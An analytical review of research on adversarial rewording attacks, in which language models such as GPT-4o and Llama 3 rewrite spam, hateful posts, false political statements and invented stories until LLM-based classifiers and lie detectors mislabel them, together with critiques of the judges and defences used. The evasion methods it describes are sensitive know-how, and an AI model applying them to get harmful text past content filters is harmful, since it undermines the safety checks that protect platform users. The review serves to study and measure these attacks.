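On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost $0.070 per text and Static Deceptor cost $0.015. On Llama-3-70B, the dynamic attack used 0.117 GPU-hours (about 7 minutes on one graphics processor) and the static attack used 0.025 (about 1.5 minutes). The ratio is about 4.7 on both models, although the dynamic attack makes only five model calls per round and the static attack makes three. The difference is probably larger than the call counts suggest because the dynamic attack's prompts include explanations and a growing record of earlier rounds.

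The main experiments used similarity thresholds of 6 for Llama 3 and 7 for GPT-4o. The researchers also repeated the attack at thresholds of 5 and 7. Llama 3 never gave a score of 5, so its results at a threshold of 5 should match those at 6. Raising the threshold to 7 cut its success rate on spam text messages from 62.9% to 40.63%, so roughly a third of its successful rewordings had probably scored 6. Its other success rates fell by 8 percentage points or less.

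With GPT-4o, the stricter threshold slightly raised the success rate on two of the four tasks. A stricter check can't do that by itself, and Sultana and colleagues attribute the increase to variation between runs. For two tasks, their paper also gives two different success rates for GPT-4o at what should be the same threshold of 7: 75% and 69% on toxic comments, and 65.48% and 59.5% on false political statements. Differences of about six points in these experiments may therefore be noise.

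### Success rates by task

The researchers attacked only harmful texts: 100 spam text messages, 300 items from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political statements rated "Pants on Fire". A malicious author would want to get such texts past a filter. But this choice also means that making a text less harmful while rewording it helps the attack, so a chatbot that softens every text would do well.

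The first four columns of numbers in the table show self-attacks. In the last column, Llama 3 is the victim classifier and GPT-4o fills every other role.

| Task | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama 3, dynamic | Llama 3, static | GPT-4o against Llama 3, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.51% | 25.25% | 63.54% | 73.96% | 53.13% |
| Second spam collection | 47.36% | 44.06% | 61.28% | 75.42% | 47.81% |
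| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.81% | 92.00% | 98.88% | 89.66% | 93.10% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 75.00% | 86.00% | 60.00% | 53.00% |
| False political statements | 65.48% | 63.10% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 60.87% |

For GPT-4o, explaining and planning clearly helped only on spam text messages, where they doubled the success rate. On the other four tasks the dynamic attack was at most five points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. For Llama 3, the static attack did better on both kinds of spam, but the researchers found that its successes there were often of poor quality.

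On all five tasks, the dynamic attack fooled Llama 3 less often when run with GPT-4o than with Llama 3 itself, by 6 to 39 points. Sultana and colleagues note that GPT-4o's success rates are similar against both victims and conclude that success depends heavily on how well the attacker's model writes. That would imply that Llama 3 is the better writer, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that Llama 3 is the more lenient judge and accepted rewordings that GPT-4o would have rejected. The experiment can't confirm this because it changed the planner, the rewriter and the judge at the same time. Having GPT-4o score the rewordings that Llama 3 accepted would isolate the judge's effect.

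### PromptAttack on newer models

Sultana and colleagues also ran Xu and colleagues' PromptAttack on the same texts. They used its strongest version, the ensemble of nine edits with five examples in each prompt, and turned off both of its filters to maximize its success rate. It had no successes in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. In the other three it succeeded on 1.00% to 1.15% of texts, which is consistent with one text each. That makes about three successes in some 1,300 attempts, whereas the original study reported an unfiltered success rate of 59.15% against GPT-3.5.

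The researchers attribute the sharp drop to the newer models, which they say are not easily misled by small perturbations or noise. This may be right, but the rerun changed the tasks as well as the models. Xu and colleagues had attacked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Neither study attacked GPT-3.5 on spam or GPT-4o on film reviews, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each change.

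The task probably affects how often small edits fool a model. Many of the film reviews are single sentences that only imply a verdict. One reviewer wrote that the Iditarod, a long dog-sled race, lasts for days and that the film "just felt like it did". Replacing "just" with "simply" made GPT-3.5 call the review positive. A typical spam message contains several signals, such as a prize, a deadline and a number to call. Changing two letters leaves all of them in place, as it does in a comment with five insults. Sultana and colleagues chose extreme examples partly because the models classify them more accurately. This choice makes small edits less likely to work, whichever model is attacked.

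PromptAttack's nine edits also include a paraphrase and a change of syntax, which are not small perturbations. With the filters off, a paraphrase that softened a hateful tweet would have counted as a success, but this almost never happened. The Deceptor attacks had a notable success rate with their first version, before any feedback, so the extra rounds do not explain the whole difference either. From the start, the dynamic attack adds an instruction that identifies the features behind the label and has the rewriter deal with them.

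Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested newer victim models in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They chose 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all classified correctly. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one in professional language with better grammar, keeping the meaning and every request. After they discarded refusals and corrupted texts, 189 rewrites were left. The rewrites fooled GPT-4o in 8 cases (4.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 in 24 (12.7%) and Grok-3 in none.

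These rates are far below those of the Deceptor attacks, but the rewriter had only one try and knew nothing about the classifier. Newer models were not always harder to fool, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out a year after GPT-4o and was fooled three times as often. Grok-3 was never fooled, but a classifier that is quick to call emails phishing is hard to fool into passing a phishing email as legitimate. On a separate set of 180 legitimate and 20 phishing emails, when the prompt listed the signs of phishing, about two out of three emails that Grok-3 flagged were legitimate.

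### What had changed in the successful rewordings

Sultana and colleagues inspected some of their adversarial examples and found four kinds of problem. They do not say how common each kind is, so the success rates can't be corrected for these problems.

The hateful and toxic texts often became less aggressive when reworded. In one published example, the planner gave instructions to keep the meaning of an offensive tweet but remove the hateful or offensive language. The rewriter replaced an insult with a neutral noun and left the rest almost unchanged. In another, a profanity-filled comment from a set of severely toxic comments became a stern complaint that another editor was harming Wikipedia's credibility. Most people would probably not call the new version toxic, and if they are right, the classifier labeled it correctly.

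A separate field of research produces such texts on purpose. In text detoxification, a model rewrites an offensive message to remove the offence but keep the point. For *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of detoxified Arabic posts, human raters judged the output of Gemini and GPT models. They found that the models removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases and preserved the meaning in 86% to 93%, depending on the model and dialect. Even if no post failed on both counts, roughly three-quarters or more of the rewritten posts must have passed on both.

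Many of the successful rewordings of hateful tweets may therefore have kept the original meaning but no longer count as hate speech. GPT-4o's results fit this account, since hate speech had the highest success rate of the five tasks and the highest average similarity score, 8.6 out of 10, of the four tasks with reported scores.

However, Sultana and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers react strongly to particular words. One tool gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence that advised people not to use a certain insult. If a classifier mostly detects words, removing them could hide hostility that is still there, which would be a real failure. Without new human labels, the results can't show whether rewording removed the hostility or only hid it from the classifier.

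When the text is a false political statement, the rewriter can change the claim. One statement said that the congressman David Cicilline "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. The explainer flagged this as probably false because the Department of Energy had made the decision. The rewritten statement said that Cicilline "supported" the guarantee, which removed the error the explainer had identified. The original rating does not show whether this new claim is true. The researchers also found that the judge had scored some statements as highly similar to the originals even though the rewriter had inserted fictional scenarios into them.

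In the spam tasks, the rewriter often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, so the success rate includes messages that nobody would send. Sultana and colleagues reply that a real spammer could put the details back. But the victim classifier was never tested on the restored messages, and a suspicious link is one of the best reasons to call a message spam.

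The fourth problem is that Llama 3, as the judge, gave high similarity scores to rewordings with missing text. Many of the static attack's spam rewordings on Llama 3 contained only fragments of the originals, yet they scored high. This at least partly explains why the static attack appeared to beat the dynamic one on spam. It had no such lead when GPT-4o was the judge, and the researchers recommend using GPT-4o.

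Rewording can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. One spam message announced important customer service news from a company called Premier and gave a number to call. The reworded version described changes to a billing process and a monthly subscription that began on 1 February, then asked the reader to call the same number to confirm some details. A strict judge should reject this version because the billing changes and the subscription are invented. But it is still spam, and arguably more dangerous, so a classifier that lets it through has made a mistake. A meaning check can discard such examples while accepting the softened tweets.

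### Why a language model gives high scores to altered texts

Sultana and colleagues had good reason to prefer a language model to a formula for judging meaning. They compared a sentence calling a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations with one calling it a complete failure that fell short of them. Although the sentences have opposite meanings, their BERTScore was 0.96 and their cosine similarity was 0.82. GPT-4o rated their similarity in meaning 1 out of 10.

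That is only one pair of short sentences, and the averages for the attacks are less reassuring. Llama 3 gave its own rewordings of hateful tweets an average of 7.7 out of 10 for keeping the meaning, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.10, which is close to what unrelated sentences might get. For toxic comments the figures were 7.7 and 0.27. Cosine similarity is unreliable for any single pair, but with a gap this wide, someone should have read a sample of the tweets and counted how many kept their meaning.

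Research on other uses of language-model judges helps to explain the fragments. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges notice errors in clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for a single flaw in one, and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. The researchers suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to examine. Rewording the prompt and having several judges vote did not fix the problem.

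The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the source and then checked them one by one. With a single prompt that followed this procedure, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. For a spam message, the list might contain the sender, the offer, the deadline and the phone number. Clinical notes are long and the missing facts were small, so a judge ought to notice more easily when most of a text message is missing, but Llama 3 evidently often failed to.

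The similarity score depends on which model judges and on how the prompt defines similarity. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven language models pairs of passages that differed in one altered sentence and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. All seven penalised an inserted "not" most, a changed name less and a swap of "and" and "or" least, but the size of the penalties varied widely between models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score was 18 with GPT-4o and 52 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. When the passages had 15 to 19 sentences and one was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o gave 16% of pairs a score that high.

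A fixed threshold for the judge's score is more lenient for long texts, because one changed sentence affects the score less. Switching to a newer judge could loosen the check just as well as tighten it, although Sultana and colleagues expect their judge to make fewer errors as language models improve. The threshold would have to be set again after a switch. The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands from the prompt, the average score that Google's Gemma 4 gave to passages with a negated sentence rose from 81 to 91.

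Comparisons with human raters give mixed results. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the judge's verdicts on whether two texts were equivalent with those of two annotators on 150 examples. The judge agreed with the annotators at kappas of 0.68 and 0.64, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.63, so the judge did about as well as a person. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a study of detoxification in nine languages, found that in six of them, not including English, an embedding-based measure matched human ratings of content similarity better than six language-model judges did.

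For hateful text, it is also hard to decide what similarity should mean. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) describes how a small edit can score as very similar but leave the harm in place or reverse the author's intent, and how a complete rewrite can remove more of the harm but depart from the author's stance. A single score from 1 to 10 does not distinguish these cases.

### One model as writer, classifier and judge

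Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a misleading success rate when the attack keeps trying until the judge accepts a version. Suppose a spam message can't pass the filter without losing its meaning, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the versions that do pass. If each of eight rounds produces a version that passes the filter and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. An attack on a thousand such messages would report a success rate of about 57% without finding any adversarial examples. In practice the errors would be correlated, which lowers the figure, but the planner also receives the judge's scores and can use them to produce versions the judge accepts, which raises it.

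Using one model in every role makes matters worse, because the judge then shares the misreadings that can inflate the results of any self-attack. If Llama 3 shortens a message to a fragment that it wrongly treats as adequate, it will probably also score that fragment as adequate. No other model or person checks the text, so the error goes undetected. Language-model judges may also favour their own writing. *AMEND* (2026), a detoxification system, lists this self-preference and a preference for longer texts among the known faults of such judges, so it uses separate critics that are not told which part of the system produced a text.

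It is unclear how strongly language models favour their own text when they judge meaning. The hallucination study compared how well its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with people on its own outputs and on those of GPT-5 nano, and concluded that the judge was not simply favouring its own model family. But that test concerned invented content, not whether two texts mean the same thing. The two relevant results in Sultana and colleagues' study, Llama 3's high scores for fragments and its higher success rates when it judged itself, could be signs of self-preference, but a weak judge with no bias towards its own text could also produce them.

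*LLM in the Loop* (2025), which built a dataset of detoxified hate speech, also had the same model rewrite each message and then judge whether the meaning was preserved. The study compared those answers with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.70, which tests one automatic measure against another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) checked paraphrased questions more carefully, combining language-model checks with an entailment filter and human annotation. Under its strictest setting, it kept a paraphrase only if independent judges such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 all agreed that it was equivalent. Five people annotated the paraphrases, and agreement exceeded 92% on every dataset. An attack could use the same procedure, though agreement would probably be lower because an attack searches for texts that are difficult to classify.

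### Transfer to other classifiers

Sultana and colleagues stored the successful examples from the dynamic attack and tested them on smaller classifiers that had not been used to make them. The table gives the share that also fooled each new classifier.

| Task | Examples written by GPT-4o | Examples written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 86.27% | 81.96% |
| Second spam collection | 99.30% | 98.90% |
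| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Toxic comments | 68.49% | 90.90% |
| False political statements | 72.00% | 100.00% |

The transfer percentages apply only to texts that had already fooled the first classifier. GPT-4o succeeded on 51.51% of the spam text messages it attacked, and 86.27% of those also fooled the second classifier, so about 44% of the messages fooled both.

The researchers take these results as evidence that the examples exploit weaknesses many models share, but a high transfer rate can't distinguish such examples from texts whose true label has changed. If a tweet is no longer offensive, every competent classifier will label it inoffensive, and the transfer rate will be close to 100%. The perfect rate on hate speech is particularly suspect, because softening is the most obvious risk in that task.

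### Three defences

The same uncertainty affects the tests of defences. The researchers tried perplexity filters, a language-model detector and paraphrasing of the input before classification.

The perplexity filters missed nearly all of the dynamic attack's examples. They did somewhat better against the static attack on Llama 3, catching 23% of its examples from the second spam collection and 15% of its spam text messages. That attack's examples include the short fragments, which may be less predictable than complete messages.

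In the second defence, a language model judged whether a text contained subtle, deliberate manipulations. It missed 92% to 100% of the examples from the two attacks and wrongly flagged up to 32% of unaltered texts. The researchers conclude that their examples are hard to tell from ordinary text. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of attack, model and task, the detector flagged a larger share of the unaltered texts than of the rewordings. With hateful tweets and GPT-4o, for example, it flagged 21% of unaltered texts and 1% of rewordings.

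The unaltered texts were probably the harmful originals, since the researchers explain false alarms in a related test by the sensitive content of the datasets. If so, the detector seems to have reacted to hostile or suspicious wording that the rewording had removed, and the result is weak evidence of how well the attack hides its edits. Prompt injection, the attack with planted instructions mentioned earlier, adds foreign text to a message, while these rewordings mostly remove wording. A model asked a similar question about prompt injection caught every example without a false alarm.

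The third defence was to have GPT-4o paraphrase each reworded text and then classify the paraphrase. The table shows how often this restored the correct label for examples from the dynamic attack.

| Task | GPT-4o as victim | Llama 3 as victim |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.57% | 16.39% |
| Second spam collection | 25.19% | 18.68% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 2.20% | 1.14% |
| Toxic comments | 1.37% | 4.50% |
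| False political statements | 10.00% | 1.45% |

Sultana and colleagues attribute the poor results on hateful and toxic text to chat models' tendency to neutralise hateful content when they paraphrase it. That is plausible, but the attack may already have removed most of the hateful content, and a defence that works on the text alone cannot recover a deleted insult. Results on spam were better, perhaps because a reworded message still has to ask the reader for something, and a second rewording can make that request plain again.

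The researchers do not report how paraphrasing affects texts that nobody has attacked. By their explanation, paraphrasing should also soften ordinary hateful posts, including those the classifier would have caught, so a platform that paraphrased every post before classifying it might let through more hate speech.

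## Experiments with people as rewriters and as judges

The experiments so far mostly used programs to reword text and judge the results, but people can do either job. People who reword text under the same rules as a language model provide a baseline for it. People can also judge how many of the rewordings that fooled the classifier kept their true label.

### People who replace single words

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 online workers attack a film-review classifier. The workers could only swap one word for another, and they saw the classifier's confidence after every round of changes. They flipped the classifier's label on 86% of the reviews when they were free to change the meaning, and on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they were told to keep the meaning and the grammar.

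Other workers then rated the sentiment of each altered review on a five-point scale. The researchers ran four word-substitution programs on the same 170 reviews and had workers rate the results the same way. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third, and estimates the share of all reviews whose label flipped while readers still saw the original sentiment.

| Attacker | Label flipped | Of these, sentiment kept | Flipped and kept | Average queries per success |
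|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| GENETIC | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People were told to preserve the meaning of the reviews they reworded, but they did so less reliably than programs with built-in limits. Sentiment changed more often in the reviews that flipped the classifier's label, and 90% of the reviews that failed to flip it kept their sentiment. Some rewrites therefore counted as successful attacks because they really had changed the sentiment.

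Later papers describe these results more favourably to people. Pfründer and colleagues write that human changes stayed valid more often than automated ones, but the sentiment ratings show the reverse. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, write that human and automated examples do not differ once validity is enforced. That fits the naturalness ratings, where the 2021 study found few significant differences among reviews that had kept their sentiment, but it does not fit the shares in the table.

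People's clearest advantage over the programs is that they use fewer queries, but the figure of 11 is too low. The web page highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier, and the researchers did not count the queries used to find those words. They also did not limit the programs to a similar number of queries.

Keeping the sentiment is also easier than keeping the meaning. One reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" he had ever seen, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest". Raters still gave the whole review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest was still a complaint. So although 93% of TextFooler's successes kept their label, fewer may have kept the reviewer's meaning.

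The 2022 paper reanalysed the examples that had kept their sentiment to study how people choose words. Programs tend to replace common words with rare ones, such as "annoying" with "galling", but people did this much less. People's substitutes were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of three of the four programs. However, 23% of the words people replaced carried sentiment, compared with 17% to 22% for the programs. Since those words decide the label, this may be one reason why people changed it so often.

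### Rewriting invented stories to pass as true

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, went from swapping words to having a language model rewrite whole texts. They used stories from Hippocorpus, for which some people wrote about an event from their own lives and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others read a summary and invented a matching story, which is still invented after it is reworded.

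The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite each of 262 invented stories twice to make it seem truthful to human readers, once with a plain request and once with instructions to add details that nobody could verify. The rewrites had little effect on the classifiers. One built on a language model fell from 78% accuracy to 71% or 77%, depending on the prompt, and a simpler one that counts words and short phrases stayed at about 64%.

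In a second study, GPT-4o wrote two versions of each story. The prompt for one included a note that human raters would treat detail as a sign of truth. The prompt for the other listed the ten features that mattered most to the word-counting classifier, such as "ago" and "year", and gave the classifier's current estimate for the story. The versions aimed at the classifier cut its accuracy to 51%, while those aimed at people left it at 63%.

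The human results mirrored this. Raters who scored only how detailed a story was gave higher scores to true stories than to invented ones, by 0.30 standard deviations on the original texts. The gap disappeared (−0.04) when the stories were reworded to fool people but remained (0.36) when they were reworded to fool the classifier, so rewording can fool a program without changing readers' judgements.

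The classifier's 51% accuracy after the attack is an average of its results on true and invented stories. It recognised only 46% of true stories both before and after the attack, but its detection of invented ones fell from 80% to 55%, a net loss of about three in ten of the lies it had caught. That is a substantial effect for a single attempt without feedback, though smaller than "chance level" suggests.

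Kleinberg and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to keep the meaning of the stories. They compared the rewordings with the originals afterwards using cosine similarity, which averaged 0.91 for versions aimed at people and 0.95 for those aimed at the classifier. They also introduced the summary check described in the first section. On a five-point scale, 244 raters scored how realistically each story followed from its summary. The averages were 3.89 for the originals and 3.83 and 3.85 for the two sets of rewordings.

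### The same instructions for people and a language model

Kleinberg and colleagues predicted that making true statements look deceptive would be harder than the reverse. Pfründer and colleagues tested both directions in an experiment, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on Hippocorpus to serve as a new lie detector. In May 2026, 330 people attacked one statement each, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 made another 330 attacks.

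People and Llama 3.3 got the same instructions. They had at most ten attempts to make a true statement look deceptive to the detector, or a deceptive one look true. Each rewrite had to keep the core facts and events recognisable, be grammatical and natural, and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt they saw the detector's label and confidence for every version so far, and the attempts ended as soon as the label changed.

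After exclusions, 501 sequences remained, 223 by people and 278 by Llama 3.3. The column for all attacks comes from the researchers' counts of successful sequences, 117 by people and 150 by Llama 3.3.

| Rewriter | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies | All attacks | Detector's AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 0.77 |

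People and Llama 3.3 were equally successful overall. However, Llama 3.3 almost always succeeded in one direction and almost never in the other, so its overall success rate would change with the mix of lies and truths in the sample.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the detector starts out 90% confident in the correct label for both a lie and a truth, Llama 3.3's average shifts of 59 points for lies and 9 for truths leave the lie at 69% truthful and the truth at 81%. The lie passes because it is over the 50% threshold, but the truth still ranks higher. People's average shifts of 39 and 34 points leave the lie at 49% and the truth at 56%, so the detector can barely distinguish them.

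This is why people lowered the AUC further even though their overall success rate was no higher. They are still not the greater threat to a lie detector, because a liar only needs a lie to be labeled truthful. An operator could catch some of the lies Llama 3.3 rewrote by requiring a higher truth score, but an attacker who knew this could keep rewriting after the label changed.

The researchers compare these figures with an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks, but that is the detector's AUC on all 505 test statements. They attacked only statements that the detector had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Every truth in that group had a truth score of 0.8 or more and every lie had one of 0.2 or less, so the AUC before the attacks was exactly 1. The attacks therefore lowered the AUC by more than the comparison with 0.86 suggests. Any rewording would have caused some of this drop, because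 statements picked for extreme scores tend to get less extreme ones when they are changed.

Only one of the four registered hypotheses was supported, the prediction that people would be better at making truths look deceptive. The researchers expected both people and Llama 3.3 to reduce the detector's performance to chance, but neither did so as measured by AUC. They also expected people to need fewer attempts, but people took 4.5 on average to reach their largest effect, while Llama 3.3 took 3.0. This difference was not significant when truths were rewritten to look like lies.

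### Why the model succeeded in only one direction

Pfründer and colleagues first tested whether Llama 3.3 was attacking the detector or whether any paraphrase by a language model makes a statement look truer. They had Llama 3.3 reword the same statements once, using a prompt that didn't mention lies or the detector. PromptAttack lacked this control.

| Original statement | Label flipped by a plain paraphrase | Label flipped by the first attempt of the attack |
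|---|---|---|
| Lie | 35.4% | 53.8% |
| Truth | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The instruction to deceive added 18.4 points, so the researchers rightly conclude that the attack was more than a by-product of rewording. Still, a plain paraphrase achieved about two-thirds as many flips as the attack's first attempt. For truths, the instruction to make them look deceptive made no difference. The human rewriters did not do the plain paraphrasing task, so it is unclear how many of their successes came from rewording alone.

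Psychologists have proposed that memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, and fewer signs of reasoning, than invented ones. People used fewer words about thinking when making a lie look true and more when making a truth look false. Llama 3.3 used fewer in both cases. The researchers infer that people have a working sense of how lies sound, even though they are poor at detecting lies, and that Llama 3.3 lacks this sense.

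They suggest two reasons why the model's changes always made statements look more truthful. Developers train chat models to be honest, which in practice mostly means factually accurate, so a model may learn to treat deception as false content and never learn the style of deceptive writing. The detector may also label a statement true unless something arouses suspicion, as people tend to. A complete rewrite can then remove many suspicious signs, whereas making a true statement look false requires adding them.

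The first reason is untested, because all the models had already had this training. The other two models tested, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, also did better at making lies look true. The gap was much smaller for Qwen 3, at 35 points of confidence against 17, than for Llama 3.3, at 60 against 10. The second reason fits poorly because the detector leaned slightly towards calling statements deceptive, recognising 83% of lies and 73% of truths among unaltered statements.

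The detector's low accuracy on other data also weakens the claim about people. It was right only 51% to 59% of the time on four other collections of lies and truths, including hotel reviews and court testimony. Much of what it had learned was probably peculiar to Hippocorpus, so people who flipped its verdict may have used its feedback to find those peculiarities rather than general signs of lying. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that testing one detector cannot settle this.

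A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.3 has a default style that happens to resemble text this detector classifies as truthful. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, distinguished Llama's rewordings from the originals with 100% accuracy on 114 test texts, compared with 70% for people's rewordings. Sultana and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation, because they attacked only harmful texts and chat models tend to soften hostile text. When texts are reworded toward only one label, the success rate may partly reflect whether the rewriter's usual style happens to match that label.

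### Whether the rewriters followed the instructions

People could not break the length limit, because the web page checked each text. For Llama 3.3, the researchers enforced the upper limit by cutting off the output, so only the lower limit depended on the model following the instruction. They excluded 52 of 330 sequences (15.8%) because at least one version was more than 20 words shorter than the original. In the plain paraphrasing control, which had one version per statement, 22 of 330 texts (6.7%) were too short.

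Qwen 3, the most successful attacker, also broke the length limit most often, in three sequences compared with one for Gemma 4. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar problem with an older model. They told GPT-4-turbo to keep almost the same length, but with one of their two prompts it cut the invented stories from an average of 275 words to 206. Language models are poor at counting words, so missing a length limit doesn't imply that they ignore the instruction to preserve meaning. It does mean that a limit in the prompt can't replace a check on the output.

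To check meaning, 349 raters applied Kleinberg and colleagues' summary check. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.56 for the originals, 3.66 for Llama 3.3's rewordings and 3.15 for people's rewordings. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated of people's rewordings one at a time until there was no longer strong evidence that they differed from the originals, which meant removing 70 of 293. They removed none of Llama 3.3's rewordings because their average was no lower than that of the originals.

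This procedure makes the groups comparable on average but sets no minimum score for an individual text. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in seven of Llama 3.3's texts scored below 3, the midpoint of the scale, and all of them stayed in the analysis. On the same assumption, nearly one in five of the original texts also scored below 3, although an original keeps its own meaning. One reason may be that the researchers had shortened the statements to about 500 characters, so a summary could mention events that no longer appeared in the text.

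The check is also coarse because a summary leaves out nearly everything. One summary says only that the family moved and got a new dog, that the dog brought joy and that he still has a lot to learn. A rewording could change the dog's breed, its price and the month it arrived and still follow from that summary. Dropping such details doesn't count against a rewording either, and may even help, because a vaguer story contains less that the summary doesn't support.

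In one published example, a person and Llama 3.3 each reworded a woman's account of picking up her niece at about 9 a.m., forgetting about dieting and eating waffles. The person's version keeps the time and the remark about dieting, and it changed the detector's verdict to truthful. Llama 3.3's version drops both details and adds that the day would "create lasting memories". Across all attacks, Llama 3.3's texts lost an average of 0.65 references to times and dates, compared with 0.27 for people's texts, but the model still did better on the summary check.

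People who succeeded were more likely to say that they had changed details (31%, compared with 12% of those who failed). One described removing specifics such as the food, and another replaced "passed away" with "dropped dead" to sound callous. Removing specifics changes a statement's content, while the change of wording affects only its tone. The raters answered only one question, so their scores don't measure grammar or naturalness, which the instructions also required.

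Counting the excluded sequences as failures lowers Llama 3.3's success rate from 54.0% to 45.5% (150 of 330). The human success rate falls from 52.5% to 39.9% (117 of 293) if the 70 low-rated texts count as failures and only the 37 participants who failed the attention checks are left out.

### People who label the reworded texts again

When readers can judge a text's label, the most direct way to test whether an attack preserved that label is to have people classify the altered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text* (2023) did this for nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Its 378 participants gave the original label to 88.78% of unaltered texts and 71.86% of altered ones.

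The first figure is needed to interpret the second, because readers also make mistakes on texts that nobody has changed. With two possible labels, let *a* be the share of unaltered texts to which readers give the original label, *b* the same share for altered texts, and *q* the share of altered texts whose true label has changed. If readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, then

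$$b = a(1-q) + (1-a)q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

For the word-substitution attacks, *q* is 0.169 / 0.776, or about 22%. Clumsy edits probably cause extra mistakes, which would make the true share lower.

*TF-Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses a separate language model to choose which words to change. Ten crowd workers judged 100 successful examples drawn from two sets of film reviews. For the longer reviews, from IMDb, they labelled 93% of the originals and 87% of the altered texts correctly. By the same formula, about 7% of the altered texts no longer fitted their original label. But the researchers discarded ratings that differed widely from each other, which are most likely to concern ambiguous texts. Even without that step, the 87% has a margin of error of about seven points either way because the sample was only 100 texts.

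After researchers trained it to fool the classifier, the paraphrasing model in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* kept the true label in 59% of its successful examples. Before that training, it kept the label in every case that people checked, but it fooled the classifier far less often. The label changes seem to come from training the model to fool the classifier rather than from paraphrasing itself.

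*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) analyses the TextTrojaners entry at CheckThat!, a word-level attack. Of the adversarial examples that people judged, 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack used a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The authors suspect that deleting words caused most of the nonsense.

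None of these experiments tests whole-text rewriting by an instruction-following model. The closest is the reading-comprehension study by Levy and colleagues, who discarded 18.3% of the passages GPT-4 edited because the correct answer had changed. However, they had designed the attack themselves, and they were checking answers to questions, not labels. There is no comparable figure for the self-attacks on sentiment and hate speech, where the main worry is that rewriting softens the text.

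*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) had human evaluators and GPT-4 pick the most natural example from a language-model attack and two older word-substitution programs. Both chose the language model's version more than half the time. Like the linguists' comparison in the TREPAT study, this comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't show how many examples kept their label.

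People's judgements can also show where an automatic judge goes wrong. In *SPARTA* (2025), the researchers reworded instructions for systems that pick out objects in images, and a version of the language model Qwen3 rated each rewording from 1 to 5 for sameness of meaning. The researchers then read 310 pairs themselves. Among the 100 pairs rated 3 or 4, they found only four true paraphrases marked too low. Most of the judge's errors were rewordings that changed the meaning but still scored 5. Some of these were more than twice as long as the original, and a few read like riddles. Raising the threshold cannot remove errors that already have the top score, so people need to read the best-rated examples when an attack is checked this way.

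## Comparisons with earlier paraphrase networks

Researchers attacked classifiers with reworded sentences for years before chatbots were available. They either translated texts into another language and back or trained networks on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. These methods are a better baseline for a prompted language model than word-substitution programs, which don't reword whole sentences.

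### Back-translation and the 2018 network

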